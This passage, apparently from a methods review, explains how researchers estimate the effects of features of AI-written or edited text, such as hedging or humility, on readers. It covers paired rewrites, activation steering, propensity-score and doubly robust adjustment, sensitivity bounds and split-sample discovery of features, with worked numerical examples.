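Subtracting the first rewrite from the original gives $\tau - c$, which is off by $c$, the effect of the spelling. Subtracting the first rewrite from the second rewrite (made from the first) gives $\tau$. In the example, $\tau$ is 0 and $c$ is 2, so the first estimate is $-2$ and the second is 0. As Reber and colleagues scrambled more of the words, the estimate from a single rewrite became more biased, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

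Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect must add to the effect of the feature. The second assumption would fail if, say, spelling mistakes did more damage to a confident text than to a hedged one. That failure seems more likely with people than with a scoring program, and the study had no human readers.

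The table also assumes that the second rewrite makes no further unintended changes. This is reasonable for spelling, which the model can correct only once. But a model might shorten a text a little on every pass. The last row would then be $\mu + \tau + 2c$, and the estimate would be $\tau + c$. For originals that lack the feature, the same reasoning gives $\tau - c$. The two errors cancel if half of the originals have the feature and $c$ is the same for both kinds.

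The same balance helps in the humility experiment, where editors changed each text only once. If editing made every text clumsier by the same amount, humility would look worse where editors added it and better where they removed it. With 176 originals of one kind and 167 of the other, these two effects would nearly cancel. Balance couldn't have helped in the vowel test, because only one kind of review had spelling mistakes to correct.

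Rewriting a text twice doesn't remove changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked language models to make short texts sound more or less persuasive while keeping the length similar. The models still tended to write somewhat longer texts when aiming for more persuasion and shorter ones when aiming for less. Even after repeated rewriting, the more persuasive version of a text will therefore still tend to be longer.

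Pauli and colleagues also had models only paraphrase texts that already used persuasive language. All the models tended to make the texts sound less persuasive, and human raters confirmed this for one model, LLaMA 3. An untouched original is therefore a poor comparison for a rewritten text. Shin and Kim's experiments used this comparison, testing complaints that ChatGPT had edited against ones it hadn't. Adding complaints that ChatGPT had only paraphrased would have shown how much of the gain came from rewriting alone.

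### Steering the model while it writes

Researchers can alter a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text, instead of telling the model what to change. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that translates the activations into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at any moment. Many entries correspond to a recognizable concept, such as insults or Marxism.

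Feldman and colleagues first choose which entry to use. They start with texts that are already labelled, such as comments at Californian city council meetings scored for civility. They use a statistical model to find the entries that best separate civil from uncivil comments. They then read public descriptions of these entries and select by hand the ones that make a sensible hypothesis.

Next comes the steering itself. Each entry has a direction $d$ in the space of activations. While the model writes a reply to one of the texts, the researchers replace its activations $a$ at one layer with

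$a' = a + \alpha \lVert a \rVert d$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the size of the activations and $\alpha$ is the steering factor. Multiplying by $\lVert a \rVert$ keeps the push in proportion to what is already there. Feldman and colleagues tried 25 values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 1.2, on 300 texts from each of three collections. For each entry they steered, this produced 7,500 replies.

Turning up $\alpha$ doesn't guarantee that more of the concept appears in the reply, so Feldman and colleagues score each entry's results for intensity and coherence. *Intensity* is the average similarity between $d$ and the activations for each piece of the reply. In a good entry, intensity rises steeply and in a straight line as $\alpha$ increases. For some entries it stayed flat and then suddenly jumped, and for others it never responded. To measure *coherence*, another language model grades each reply from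 0 for gibberish to 3 for fluent text. Feldman and colleagues rank the entries by the product of the two scores. Entries from the middle layers ranked highest in all three models they tested.

A high coherence score doesn't show that the rest of the text stayed the same. In one of their examples, a resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers, and the researchers steer the reply towards insults. With $\alpha$ at 0, the reply supports the ban. At 0.2 it politely opposes the ban, and at 0.5 it sneers at the resident. The reply's position changed before any insults appeared, so readers' reactions to the steered reply would partly be reactions to its position. The coherence grader couldn't have detected this change, because its instructions are to judge only fluency and relevance and to disregard tone.

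Feldman and colleagues accept that steering rarely changes only one feature, and they propose to adjust for the other changes statistically. They tested this on simulated outcomes and didn't show the replies to any readers. They also cite benchmarks in which steering with sparse autoencoders does worse than other methods. The main advantage of steering is that researchers can vary how strongly a feature appears. For features that a plain instruction can describe, such as hedging, rewriting is probably the better method to try first.

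### Checking what changed

Whichever method they use, researchers need to check their texts before relying on them. A manipulation check tests whether the target feature really changed. People outside the main experiment can rate the feature, or researchers can use a rule to count it. The check should match the label researchers give the feature. Egami and colleagues consider a label good if people who have read it are not much surprised by the text itself.

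A second set of checks covers the features that should have stayed fixed, such as length, the number of claims, the position taken and the friendliness of the tone. Estimating how much a difference in one of these could bias the result is more useful than reporting that the difference was not statistically significant, because a small check can easily miss a real difference. Suppose an extra 100 words raise agreement by 3 percentage points. If hedged texts are 13 words longer, length contributes about 0.4 points. That is tolerable if hedging itself has an effect of 5 points, but not if the effect is 0.5 points.

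Another check is to rewrite a text to change the target feature, then rewrite it again to change the feature back. If the rewrites change nothing else, the final version should get the same response as the original. Reber and colleagues tried this on a collection of chatbot conversations and found that the scores had shifted, so the rewrites must have changed something else. But a flawed rewrite can still pass this check. If a model adds words to make a text more persuasive and cuts them when it reverses the change, the final version will match the original, even though the two versions that readers compare differ in length.

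When a text fails a check, researchers should drop it and its partner, as Tierney and colleagues did with originals that had no valid edit left. Ideally they do this before seeing how readers responded. Dropping readers who failed to notice the feature is riskier. People who notice hedges may be more careful or more sceptical than people who don't, so removing those who don't notice them from only one group would undo the random assignment.

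### Why one text per condition is not enough

Suppose a researcher has thousands of people read one hedged answer and thousands more read one confident answer. The researcher can precisely estimate the difference between the effects of those two answers. But this may be a poor estimate of the effect of hedging, because one answer may also contain a better example or a clumsy sentence.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of texts within a condition, meaning how far the average response to one text typically lies from the average over all texts of that kind. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of readers' responses to the same text. With $k$ texts and $n$ readers in each condition, and separate texts in the two conditions, the standard error of the difference is

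$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{2s^2}{n}}$

More readers shrink only the second term. If $\sigma$ is 4 pp and $s$ is 25 pp, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Texts per condition | 1,000 readers per condition | 10,000 readers | Unlimited readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With one text per condition, the standard error can't fall below 5.7 percentage points, however many people take part. With 50 texts, the minimum is 0.8 points. Fifty texts and 1,000 readers give a much more precise estimate than one text and 10,000 readers. The usual analysis underestimates the standard error because it leaves out the first term. With one text and 1,000 readers per condition, it would give 1.1 points.

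Using pairs of texts makes the estimate much more precise because whatever the two versions share cancels out. The effect can still vary from pair to pair. If the effect of adding hedges varies with a standard deviation of 2 pp, the standard error can't fall below 2 pp with one pair or 0.3 pp with 50, however many people take part.

*The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2022) tested 336 arguments about British politics, covering 14 rhetorical elements, such as appeals to authority and personal attacks, on both sides of 12 issues. People read two arguments at a time and said which was more persuasive. Appeals to authority were among the strongest on average, and personal attacks and metaphors were the weakest. But arguments that used the same element differed much more than these averages did, and some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments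 of all. A study with only one appeal to authority and one metaphor could easily have found the metaphor more persuasive.

In a second experiment, Blumenau and Lauderdale found that these judgments strongly predicted how much an argument changed people's stated attitudes. This gives some reason to think that rated persuasiveness in the humility experiment also predicts attitude change.

Using many texts doesn't remove confounding. Blumenau and Lauderdale used whole arguments, and those that appeal to authority may nearly always share another feature, such as the name of an institution or a more formal tone. Averaging over 24 such arguments doesn't separate the effect of the appeal from the effects of the other features they share. Researchers need both many texts and a method that holds the rest of each text fixed.

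The texts must also vary in the ways the conclusion is meant to cover. Fong and Grimmer's 100 versions of the commitment all describe the same law, so averaging across them accounts for differences in wording but not in subject. Fifty paraphrases of the parking answer would show the effect of hedging in that answer, but very little about its effect in medical advice.

### What readers infer from a hedge

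Even an edit that changes only one feature of a text can change more than one of the reader's beliefs. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives the example of a survey that describes an imaginary country as "a democracy", which also changes people's beliefs about where the country is. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about the background of the scenario. A hedge can break this condition, because people who read that rents will "probably" fall may conclude that the writer knows less about housing than one who says that rents will fall.

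Whether that conclusion is a bias or part of the effect depends on the question. In the surveys Dafoe and colleagues have in mind, the scenario represents a real-world situation. For example, researchers might want to know whether people are less willing to use force against a country because it is a democracy. If people picture the democracy in Europe and the dictatorship elsewhere, their answers partly reflect geography, which biases the result.

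An AI answer in an experiment is what users would actually read, not a stand-in for something else. If "probably" makes participants think less of the model's expertise, it may well do the same to users outside the experiment. A developer who wants to know what will happen if a model hedges more should therefore count this reaction as part of the effect.

Readers can infer a writer's expertise from a hedge. This inference is a problem when a study asks a narrower question, such as whether people respond to the stated uncertainty itself when their trust in the source stays the same. It is also a problem when participants know less about the source than real users do. In an anonymous text, a hedge is one of the few clues to the writer's expertise, but somebody who has used the same chatbot for a year has better evidence and may barely react to one "probably".

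Hedging may lower agreement partly by making the source seem less expert. To test this, researchers can tell a random half of the readers in both the hedged and unhedged groups that the source has been right on 90% of similar questions. If hedging lowers agreement by 3 percentage points among readers who aren't told this and by 1 point among those who are, beliefs about expertise probably matter. The developer of a chatbot with a well-known record should then expect an effect closer to 1 point.

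Dafoe and colleagues found that adding background details evens out readers' beliefs across versions of a text, but only about those details and closely related ones. Readers who know the source's record may still take a hedge as a sign of evasiveness. Another approach is to build a natural experiment into the scenario by telling readers that the attribute came about by chance. This can even out all kinds of background beliefs, but it would hardly work for a hedge, because readers who knew that a coin flip had put "probably" into the sentence would learn nothing from the word. Fong and Grimmer likewise think that this approach is often impossible with text.

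Sometimes the text states what readers would otherwise have to infer. The humble version of the gun control opinion includes the words "I'm no expert", and so do two of the six statements that Tierney and colleagues used for training. If many writers and editors copied the phrase, humble texts may have seemed less persuasive because their authors denied having expertise. Such denials are part of humility as the study defines it, but an AI answer can include a hedge such as "rents will probably fall" without disclaiming knowledge of housing. An experiment on hedging should therefore leave such disclaimers out or vary them separately.

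## Can statistical adjustment remove the influence of the rest of the text?

Edits often change more than the intended feature, and many useful collections of texts contain no edited pairs. Researchers can then try to remove the influence of the rest of the text by comparing texts that differ in the feature but are otherwise alike. The main methods assume that readers were randomly assigned to texts. They adjust only for confounding within the text, so they can't correct for the lack of random assignment in chat logs.

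In the earlier example, 80% of factual answers were long, compared with 20% of the others. The raw difference in agreement was 3.8 pp, although facts added only 2 pp. Suppose half of all the answers are factual. An analyst who has measured length can calculate each answer's propensity score, the probability that a text has the feature given the rest of the text. The score is 0.2 for short answers and 0.8 for long ones. The analyst weights each factual answer by 1 divided by its score, and each other answer by 1 divided by (1 minus its score). A short factual answer therefore gets a weight of 5, and a long one gets 1.25. After weighting, average agreement is 53.5 for factual answers and 51.5 for the others, so the difference equals the true effect of 2 pp.

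Real texts differ in far more ways than length, and nobody can list them all, so researchers convert the whole text into numbers. The simplest method, a bag of words, counts how often each word occurs but ignores word order, so it misses much of the tone and context. An embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text, captures much more.

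The embedding also captures the feature under study. If it encodes that an answer contains nine figures, the propensity score is 1, and there are no comparable answers without facts. Feldman and colleagues found that full embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether a steered text was high or low in the target concept. They describe the resulting dilemma of choosing between a rich representation that leaves no overlap and a poor one that omits confounding features.

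Scores close to 0 or 1 are also a problem. A factual text with a score of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, but one with a score of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, so a few unusual texts can determine the result. Analysts can trim such texts from the data or winsorize the scores, which means resetting extreme ones to a limit such as 0.1 or 0.9. But trimming changes the $P^*$ to which the estimate applies, and winsorizing leaves some confounding.

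### Combining two models

Lin and colleagues estimate isolated effects with a propensity model $p(r)$ and an outcome model $g(a, r)$, which predicts a reader's response from the feature $a$ and a representation $r$ of the rest of the text. If $P^*$ is the whole collection of $n$ texts, their estimate is

$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[g(1, r_i) - g(0, r_i)\right] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\gamma_i\left[Y_i - g(a_i, r_i)\right]$

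where $\gamma_i$ is $1/p(r_i)$ for texts with the feature and $-1/(1-p(r_i))$ for texts without it. The first sum is the outcome model's own estimate of the effect. The second corrects it, using the model's prediction errors.

Suppose the outcome model ignores length and predicts 54.4 for every factual answer and 50.6 for every other answer. The first sum is then 3.8 pp, the raw difference. The second sum looks like this:

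| Answers | Share of all answers | Weight $\gamma$ | Average error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, short | 10% | 5 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Factual, long | 40% | 1.25 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Other, short | 40% | −1.25 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Other, long | 10% | −5 | +2.4 | −1.2 |

The contributions add up to −1.8, lowering the estimate to 2 pp. If the outcome model had been right instead, its errors would have averaged zero in every row, and wrong weights would not have biased the estimate. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. It does not protect against a confounding feature that is missing from $r$, because both models rely on $r$.

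When overlap is poor, Lin and colleagues suggest using only the texts that have the feature as $P^*$. The propensity score then must be below 1 but can be 0. For example, if no very short answer is factual, the analyst can leave out very short answers because the target contains none.

### How much could an omitted feature matter?

No representation captures everything in a text, so Lin and colleagues also bound the error that the omissions can cause. They measure *fidelity* as $\sigma^2 = E[(Y - g)^2]$, the average squared error of the outcome model, and *overlap* as $\nu^2 = E[\gamma^2]$, the average squared weight. Despite the names, smaller values are better for both. In the example, $\nu^2$ is 6.25. It would be 4 if every propensity score were 0.5, and about 101 if every score were 0.01 or 0.99.

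The bias from omitted features then satisfies

$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$

Here $C_Y^2$ is the share of the outcome model's remaining error that the omitted features would explain, and $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which including them would raise the average squared weight. The analyst has to judge how large these could plausibly be. The robustness value, $|\hat{\tau}|/(\sigma\nu)$, is the value of $C_Y C_D$ at which the bias could be as large as the estimated effect.

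Suppose the estimated effect is 2 pp, $\sigma$ is 25 pp and $\nu$ is 2.5. The robustness value is 2/62.5, or 0.032. In the worst case, omitted features could therefore account for the whole effect if they explained 3.2% of the remaining error and raised the average squared weight by 3.2%. For an effect of 10 pp, both figures would have to be 16%. Weak omitted features could thus account for small effects on varied readers, even when the sample is large enough to make those effects statistically significant.

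Lin and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews, using simulated "helpful" votes that depended on ten categories of words. They studied one category at a time and adjusted for between two and nine of the others. The estimates generally got closer to the truth as they adjusted for more categories, while overlap got worse. But adjusting for more of the text isn't always better. In a harder version of the test, the estimate for internet slang began to move away from the truth after six categories, and adding the last one made overlap much worse.

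A second test compared estimates from Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs with the result of a clinical trial. The confidence intervals from all the representations included both the trial's result and zero. Compressing two of the embeddings to 200 numbers each moved their estimates inside the trial's margin of error. This test is less relevant to AI answers than the first, because it used the posts as records of which drug the writers had taken and how much weight they had lost, and did not measure how readers reacted to them.

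The researchers also showed how to choose plausible values for $C_Y$ and $C_D$. They removed information that ought to matter, such as words about exercise, and calculated how much explanatory power was lost. Removing the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" reduced explanatory power much more, but omitting that much still couldn't have changed the sign of their preferred estimate. (The estimate could still have had the wrong sign by chance, since its confidence interval included zero.) An evaluator of AI answers could leave out length or the number of claims to judge what values are plausible, though an unknown feature could matter more than any of the known ones.

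### A benchmark with known effects

Tierney and colleagues checked several methods against their humility experiment, whose paired edits provide an estimate of the true effect. They built 100 semi-synthetic datasets from real texts and partly altered ratings. To create confounding, they made a text's chance of selection depend on how respectful evaluators had found it. They also raised the ratings of respectful texts, lowered those of disrespectful ones, and added an effect of humility. They reduced the five-point ratings to two categories because one method can't handle more.

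TextCause trains a language model to predict how readers respond to a text with the feature and without it, then averages the difference between the two predictions. The treatment-ignorant (TI) estimator starts in the same way but uses the two predictions as its summary of the text. It estimates propensity scores from this summary and combines them with the predictions in a doubly robust formula. The summary is meant to leave out wording that doesn't help predict readers' responses, including much of the wording that reveals whether the feature is present.

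Neither method recovered the known effect. TextCause consistently gave estimates near zero, and the TI estimator's results were close to the unadjusted difference between humble and other texts. Weighting by propensity scores from a bag of words almost always recovered the true effect, but an outcome model based on the same word counts did not. An analyst who didn't already know the effect would have had no easy way to tell which of these two to trust.

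Tierney and colleagues blame a lack of overlap. In every dataset, the TI estimator gave at least one text a propensity score of exactly 0 or 1, so they could not compute its estimate without trimming or winsorizing. In the run they report in detail, 15% to 33% of texts, depending on the outcome, had TI scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 17% for the bag of words.

Overlap can't fully explain the failures, though. For the two persuasiveness outcomes, the TI estimator had no more extreme scores than the bag of words (15% and 17%), and it still failed. Tierney and colleagues point out that its estimates were close to the unadjusted difference, which suggests that its summary also missed the confounding. They think TextCause failed because its representation encoded humility itself, which left the model with no comparable texts to learn a difference from.

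The study's definition of humility includes respect for other people's beliefs, so the confounder added to the benchmark, respectfulness, overlaps with the feature being tested. A method that adjusted fully for respectfulness might have removed part of the effect it was supposed to find.

The comparison by Tierney and colleagues also covers few models. TextCause and the TI estimator both used DistilBERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards. The public code for TextCause also trains the representation partly to predict the feature, contrary to the description in its paper, and Tierney and colleagues kept that setting. Tierney and colleagues didn't test embeddings from larger models, the method of Imai and Nakamura, or the residualization that Feldman and colleagues propose. Their comparison between word counts and one small model can't show whether a language model can be too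 large, which is the question in their paper's subtitle.

### Using the generating model's own representation

In their method, GenAI-Powered Inference (GPI), Imai and Nakamura represent each text by the internal state of the model that produces it. They have Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, either write new texts or repeat existing ones word for word. They then record the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word), which consists of 4,096 numbers. An evaluator could apply GPI to a closed chatbot's answers by having an open model repeat them.

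If the model always picks the most likely next token, its internal state fully determines the text, so adjusting for the whole state would leave no overlap. Imai and Nakamura instead look for a *deconfounder*, a summary $f(h)$ of the internal state $h$ that keeps only the information, other than the feature, that affects readers' responses. Formally, once the feature and $f(h)$ are known, the average response must not depend on the rest of $h$.

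They find it by training a neural network to minimize

$\sum_i \left[Y_i - \mu_{a_i}(f(h_i))\right]^2$

The first layer computes $f(h)$. The network then splits into two branches, $\mu_1$ for texts with the feature and $\mu_0$ for texts without it, and each predicts readers' responses. Because the branches already separate the two groups, $f(h)$ doesn't have to encode the feature. Suppose the feature is whether a politician's biography mentions military service. If the word "army" affects readers only by indicating that service, encoding it in $f(h)$ won't improve the predictions. Some older methods also train the summary to predict the feature, which pushes the propensity scores towards 0 and 1.

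The last stage is double machine learning. Imai and Nakamura split the data into parts and set one aside. They train the network on half of the remaining data and estimate propensity scores from $f(h)$ on the other half. They then apply the doubly robust formula to the part they set aside, repeat this for every part, and average the results. Evaluating the models on data they weren't trained on keeps overfitting from distorting the estimate. The formula makes the remaining bias depend on the product of the two models' errors, so, roughly speaking, two errors of 10% leave a bias of 1%.

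All this depends on separability, the assumption that the feature can change without changing the confounding features. Imai and Nakamura prove that separability implies overlap, and they used simulations to find out what happens without it. Llama 3 wrote 4,000 biographies of invented politicians, and the researchers simulated readers' responses with a true effect between 10 and 20 points. In the separable case, the feature was military service, and the confounding features were sentiment and whether the text was about politics and education. In the other case, the feature and one confounding feature were two topics that shared most of their typical words. The table shows the average bias of each method over 200 simulations, and how often GPI's 95% confidence interval contained the truth:

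| Confounding | No adjustment | TI estimator | GPI | GPI intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, weak | 3.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 94% |
| Separable, moderate | 8.0 | 2.1 | −1.1 | 95% |
| Separable, strong | 86.0 | 208 | −14.6 | 88% |
| Not separable, weak | 2.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0% |
| Not separable, moderate | 4.4 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 0% |
| Not separable, strong | 44.0 | 207 | 76.3 | 0% |

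GPI did much better than the alternatives when the features were separable. Even then, its bias under strong confounding was about as large as the effect itself, though its very wide confidence intervals made the uncertainty clear. When the features were not separable, GPI did worse than no adjustment, and its confidence intervals never contained the true effect. An analyst who picks an inseparable feature may therefore get an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong.

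GPI also came close to the experimental results in a test with real readers. In the Hong Kong experiment with randomly assembled texts, it estimated the effect of the commitment argument at 6.2 pp in 2019 and 2.0 pp in 2020, compared with the original estimates of 5.2 and 2.7 pp. TextCause and the TI estimator were close to the original estimate for 2020 but far from it for 2019, at 26.6 and 24.4 pp. Because random assembly had already removed most of the confounding, the test shows that GPI added little bias, but it is weaker evidence of how much confounding GPI can remove.

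### Can separability be checked?

Tierney and colleagues object that an earlier version of this work rests on an untestable assumption. They say the confounding features must take up fewer dimensions in the language model's representation than the treatment does, and that nobody can verify this because the model is a black box. The June 2026 version instead states that the confounding features must have far fewer dimensions than the text as a whole, and that separability must hold. The objection is still reasonable, because data can cast doubt on these assumptions but can't confirm them.

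Imai and Nakamura now offer three diagnostics. The first is a plot of the propensity scores. In the simulations without separability, the scores of texts that lacked the feature clustered near zero. The second is the independence-of-support score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the range of the deconfounder differs between texts with and without the feature. GPI scored 0.04 in both rounds of the Hong Kong experiment. The two older methods scored 0.28 in the 2019 round, where they went badly wrong, and 0.07 in 2020.

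Both checks can detect a deconfounder that contains too much, but not one that contains too little. A deconfounder that contained no information would pass both. It would give every text the same propensity score, so the estimate would equal the unadjusted difference. Analysts therefore also need evidence that the deconfounder predicts readers' responses, and a sensitivity analysis such as the one by Lin and colleagues.

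The third diagnostic is to have a person or a language model change only the feature, collect responses to the altered texts, and apply GPI again. The new estimate should be close to the old one. This is the most direct check of whether the feature can be changed alone, but it requires new texts and new readers, which is most of the work of a randomized edit.

### Subtracting the feature from the embedding

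Feldman and colleagues try to preserve overlap by removing the feature from the embedding before adjusting for the embedding. They predict each number in the embedding from the feature alone and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted values, a method called residualization. If the feature is either present or absent, this amounts to grouping the texts by whether they have it and subtracting each group's average embedding from the embeddings in that group. A cruder version drops the embedding's first principal component, which is the direction in which the texts vary most. That component carried much of the information about the feature.

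They prove that the bias after adjusting for any such set of controls is at most $2L\delta$. $\delta$ measures how much the rest of the text still differs between the two groups after adjustment, and $L$ is the most that each unit of difference can change readers' responses. If length is the only other feature, each extra 100 words changes agreement by at most 3 pp, and the groups still differ by 20 words, then the bias is at most 1.2 pp.

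Residualization can leave $\delta$ large because it removes average differences in confounding features along with the feature itself. Suppose factual answers average 250 words and the others 150, and one number in the embedding records length. After the subtraction, a factual answer of 250 words and a non-factual one of 150 words both have the value 0. The adjustment then treats them as equally long, although it was supposed to correct for their difference in length. In an ordinary linear regression, adjusting for residualized controls gives the same difference between the groups as not adjusting at all. More flexible models can use other patterns in the data, but the controls no longer contain the average differences between the groups.

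In simulations by Feldman and colleagues, residualization produced much less bias than adjusting for the full embedding. But the researchers generated the simulated responses from the residualized embeddings, so average differences that residualization had removed could not affect the outcome. The simulations therefore left out the problem most likely to matter with real readers. They also didn't report a comparison with the unadjusted difference, which would have been useful.

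Wibisono and Wang avoid the overlap problem by changing the definition of a feature. Each text gets a score strictly between 0 and 1, such as the share of raters who would call it formal, and counts as formal with that probability. Every text then has some chance of counting as formal and some chance of not, so overlap holds by definition. But texts with high scores may share other properties. Unless the analyst holds those fixed, the result is closer to a natural effect than to an isolated one.

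### What adjustment adds to a randomized edit

When researchers randomly assign readers to the original or the edited version of a text, they know the propensity score is one half for every pair and don't have to estimate it, so the weights in the doubly robust formula are correct. An outcome model that uses properties both versions share, such as the topic, can make the estimate more precise, and even a bad model won't bias it.

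Adjustment can also correct for side effects of editing if researchers have measured them and they vary from pair to pair. Suppose hedged versions are 13 words longer on average, but some are shorter than their partners and others are 40 words longer. The researcher can plot each pair's difference in agreement against its difference in length and read off the value where the lengths are equal. If agreement is 1.2 pp lower on average for hedged versions and each extra word adds 0.03 pp, the estimated effect of hedging at equal length is −1.6 pp. This assumes that pairs with a larger difference in length don't also differ more in something else, such as the number of hedges. If every edit added about 13 words, no pairs would be close to equal in length, and the researcher would need new edits.

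The same applies to steering. In the leaf-blower example, the replies turned against the resident's proposed ban before they became insulting. Coders could record each reply's position, and the analyst could then compare polite and insulting replies that take the same side. If all the insulting replies oppose the ban, the analyst needs new texts to separate the effect of the insults from the effect of the position.

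When no edited versions of the answers are available, adjustment is a reasonable way to screen features. An evaluator who has already shown 2,000 different answers to randomly chosen readers could estimate the effects of a dozen features with little extra work, adjusting separately with word counts, an embedding and GPI. If the estimates for a feature differ by more than the effect the evaluator cares about, or if its robustness value is low, that feature needs a randomized edit. So does any feature whose effect will decide how a model is trained, because the methods could agree even if they all missed the same confounding feature.

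## How are features found and measured, and what do measurement errors do?

Adjustment methods start with labels showing which answers have the feature. Researchers have to choose the feature and label the answers, and mistakes at either step carry over into the estimated effect.

The codebook function, usually written $g$, turns a text into its label. For the parking answers, $g$ might return 1 if an answer makes at least five checkable claims and 0 otherwise. Researchers rarely know the right $g$ before looking at the texts. Egami and colleagues describe three ways to develop one: read a sample and write coding rules, hand-code some texts and train a program to imitate the coding, or let an algorithm group the texts without any labels. With each method, researchers repeatedly check the rules against the texts and revise them. They also have to name the feature that $g$ measures. A broad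 name makes a finding sound more important but usually fits the texts less well.

### Searching and testing on the same texts

Suppose an evaluator has readers' reactions to 2,000 answers and tests 20 features, none of which has any effect. Each estimate has a standard error of 1 pp. If the estimates are independent, the largest will average about 1.9 pp, and there is a 64% probability that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level. An evaluator who reports only the largest estimate will appear to have found a real effect. This mistake is easy to make with text, because the number of possible features is almost endless and people are good at explaining a pattern once they have seen it.

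A less familiar problem arises when researchers build a codebook from the texts in their own experiment. The random assignment then affects which quantity they estimate, as well as the estimate. Egami and colleagues illustrate this with an invented experiment on four people, in which the text is the outcome. If treated, persons 1 and 2 write about candidates' morals, and persons 3 and 4 write about polarization. If untreated, persons 1 and 2 write about taxes, and persons 3 and 4 write about immigration. A researcher who happens to treat persons 1 and 2 sees only morals and immigration, and builds a codebook with those two categories. Treating persons 3 and 4 instead would have produced a codebook with taxes and polarization, and treating any other pair would have produced all four categories. Because the quantity being estimated changes with the assignment, nobody can say whether such a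 method is right on average.

To fix this, researchers randomly split the data into a training set and a test set, half each by default. They develop $g$ on the training set, trying as many versions as they like, and settle the labels and the analysis plan. They then apply $g$ to the test set once to estimate the effect. In the example, the evaluator would pick the winning feature using 1,000 answers and test it on the other 1,000. If the feature has no effect, the new estimate will average zero. The estimate is less precise, however, because halving the data raises the standard error from 1 to 1.4 pp.

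All the reactions to one answer should go into the same half. Otherwise, an answer that readers love for its closing joke will make the same feature look good in both halves.

The rule against revising $g$ after opening the test set can force researchers to repeat an experiment. Egami and colleagues asked people whether a man who had entered the United States illegally should go to prison, and why. They told some people that he had a criminal record and others that he had none. After fitting their categories to the test set, they realized that some labels were inaccurate. Relabeling at that point would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they recruited another 1,000 people and ran the experiment again. This time, two team members independently labeled the categories before anyone looked at the test set.

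Splitting the data protects against chance findings but not against confounding. The same researchers looked for features of 113,424 consumer complaints that led companies to respond on time, using 10% of the complaints for discovery and 90% for estimation. Detailed complaints were more likely to get a prompt response. But nobody had assigned complaints at random, and people who write detailed complaints may differ in other ways that affect how quickly companies respond, a problem that a larger test set would not fix.

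### Ten features of a politician's life

The split-sample approach to discovering features that affect readers goes back to *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (Fong and Grimmer, 2016). Fong and Grimmer collected 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of candidates for the US Congress and removed names and other identifying details. They then had 1,886 people read up to four biographies each and rate each candidate from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They put 2,651 of the resulting 5,303 ratings in the training set and 2,652 in the test set.

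Their algorithm, the supervised Indian Buffet Process, looks for groups of words that often appear together and help predict the ratings. A biography can have any combination of the resulting features, just as a diner can choose any combination of dishes from a buffet. Ordinary topic models instead divide each text into topics whose shares add up to 100%, so a text with more about the army must have less about something else. Researchers therefore can't separate the effect of adding one topic from the effect of reducing the others.

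The researchers chose a version with ten features, partly by statistical fit and partly by judging which version made the most sense. They applied it to the test set without using the test ratings. These are the effects they discuss, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Feature (the researchers' reading of the words) | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Military service ("war", "enlisted", "army") | +4.00 | 1.53 to 6.45 |
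| Military service ("combat", "rank", "medal") | +3.21 | 1.34 to 5.12 |
| Advanced degrees | +2.43 | 0.49 to 4.38 |
| Political experience | −2.26 | −4.26 to −0.24 |
| Legal experience | −2.34 | −4.28 to −0.29 |

These results are plausible, but other features in the set are hard to name. One combines "bronze", "Germany", "Yale" and "football", and another mixes fraternities with the air force. Even for the clear features, calling the estimates causal requires the strong assumption that readers respond the same way to any two biographies with the same ten features. Biographies that mention combat may also tend to be longer or to describe older candidates. The pair's 2023 paper, which warns that randomizing whole texts isn't enough, explicitly allows for such unmeasured features.

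### Newer ways to find features

Sparse autoencoders offer a richer list of candidate features. Before steering their model, Feldman and colleagues searched for the entries in the autoencoder's dictionary that best separated civil comments from uncivil ones. An evaluator can run the same search with readers' reactions in place of civility scores to generate hypotheses about what influences readers. A person or a language model can then compare texts that score high and low on an entry and propose a name for it, such as "gives a personal example".

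Wibisono and Wang search for a feature directly instead of choosing from a list. Their *maximally influential feature* is the scoring function $f$ that produces the largest difference in average outcome between texts that display the feature and texts that don't. A setting they call the budget controls how common the feature may be. Smaller budgets favour narrow features with large effects over features that many texts share. For course descriptions, they restrict the search to style, which the instructor can change. The method can also suggest a revised version of a description that scores higher on the feature.

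Chance distorts an estimate most when researchers pick the largest effect out of everything the data allow, so the effect needs to be estimated again with new texts and readers. The feature's name also needs a test, because the estimated effect is that of the score, and a name such as "concrete" is only someone's interpretation of the score. An evaluator can give raters the name alone, have them label new answers, and check whether the effect remains when their labels replace the score.

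### Counting claims with a language model

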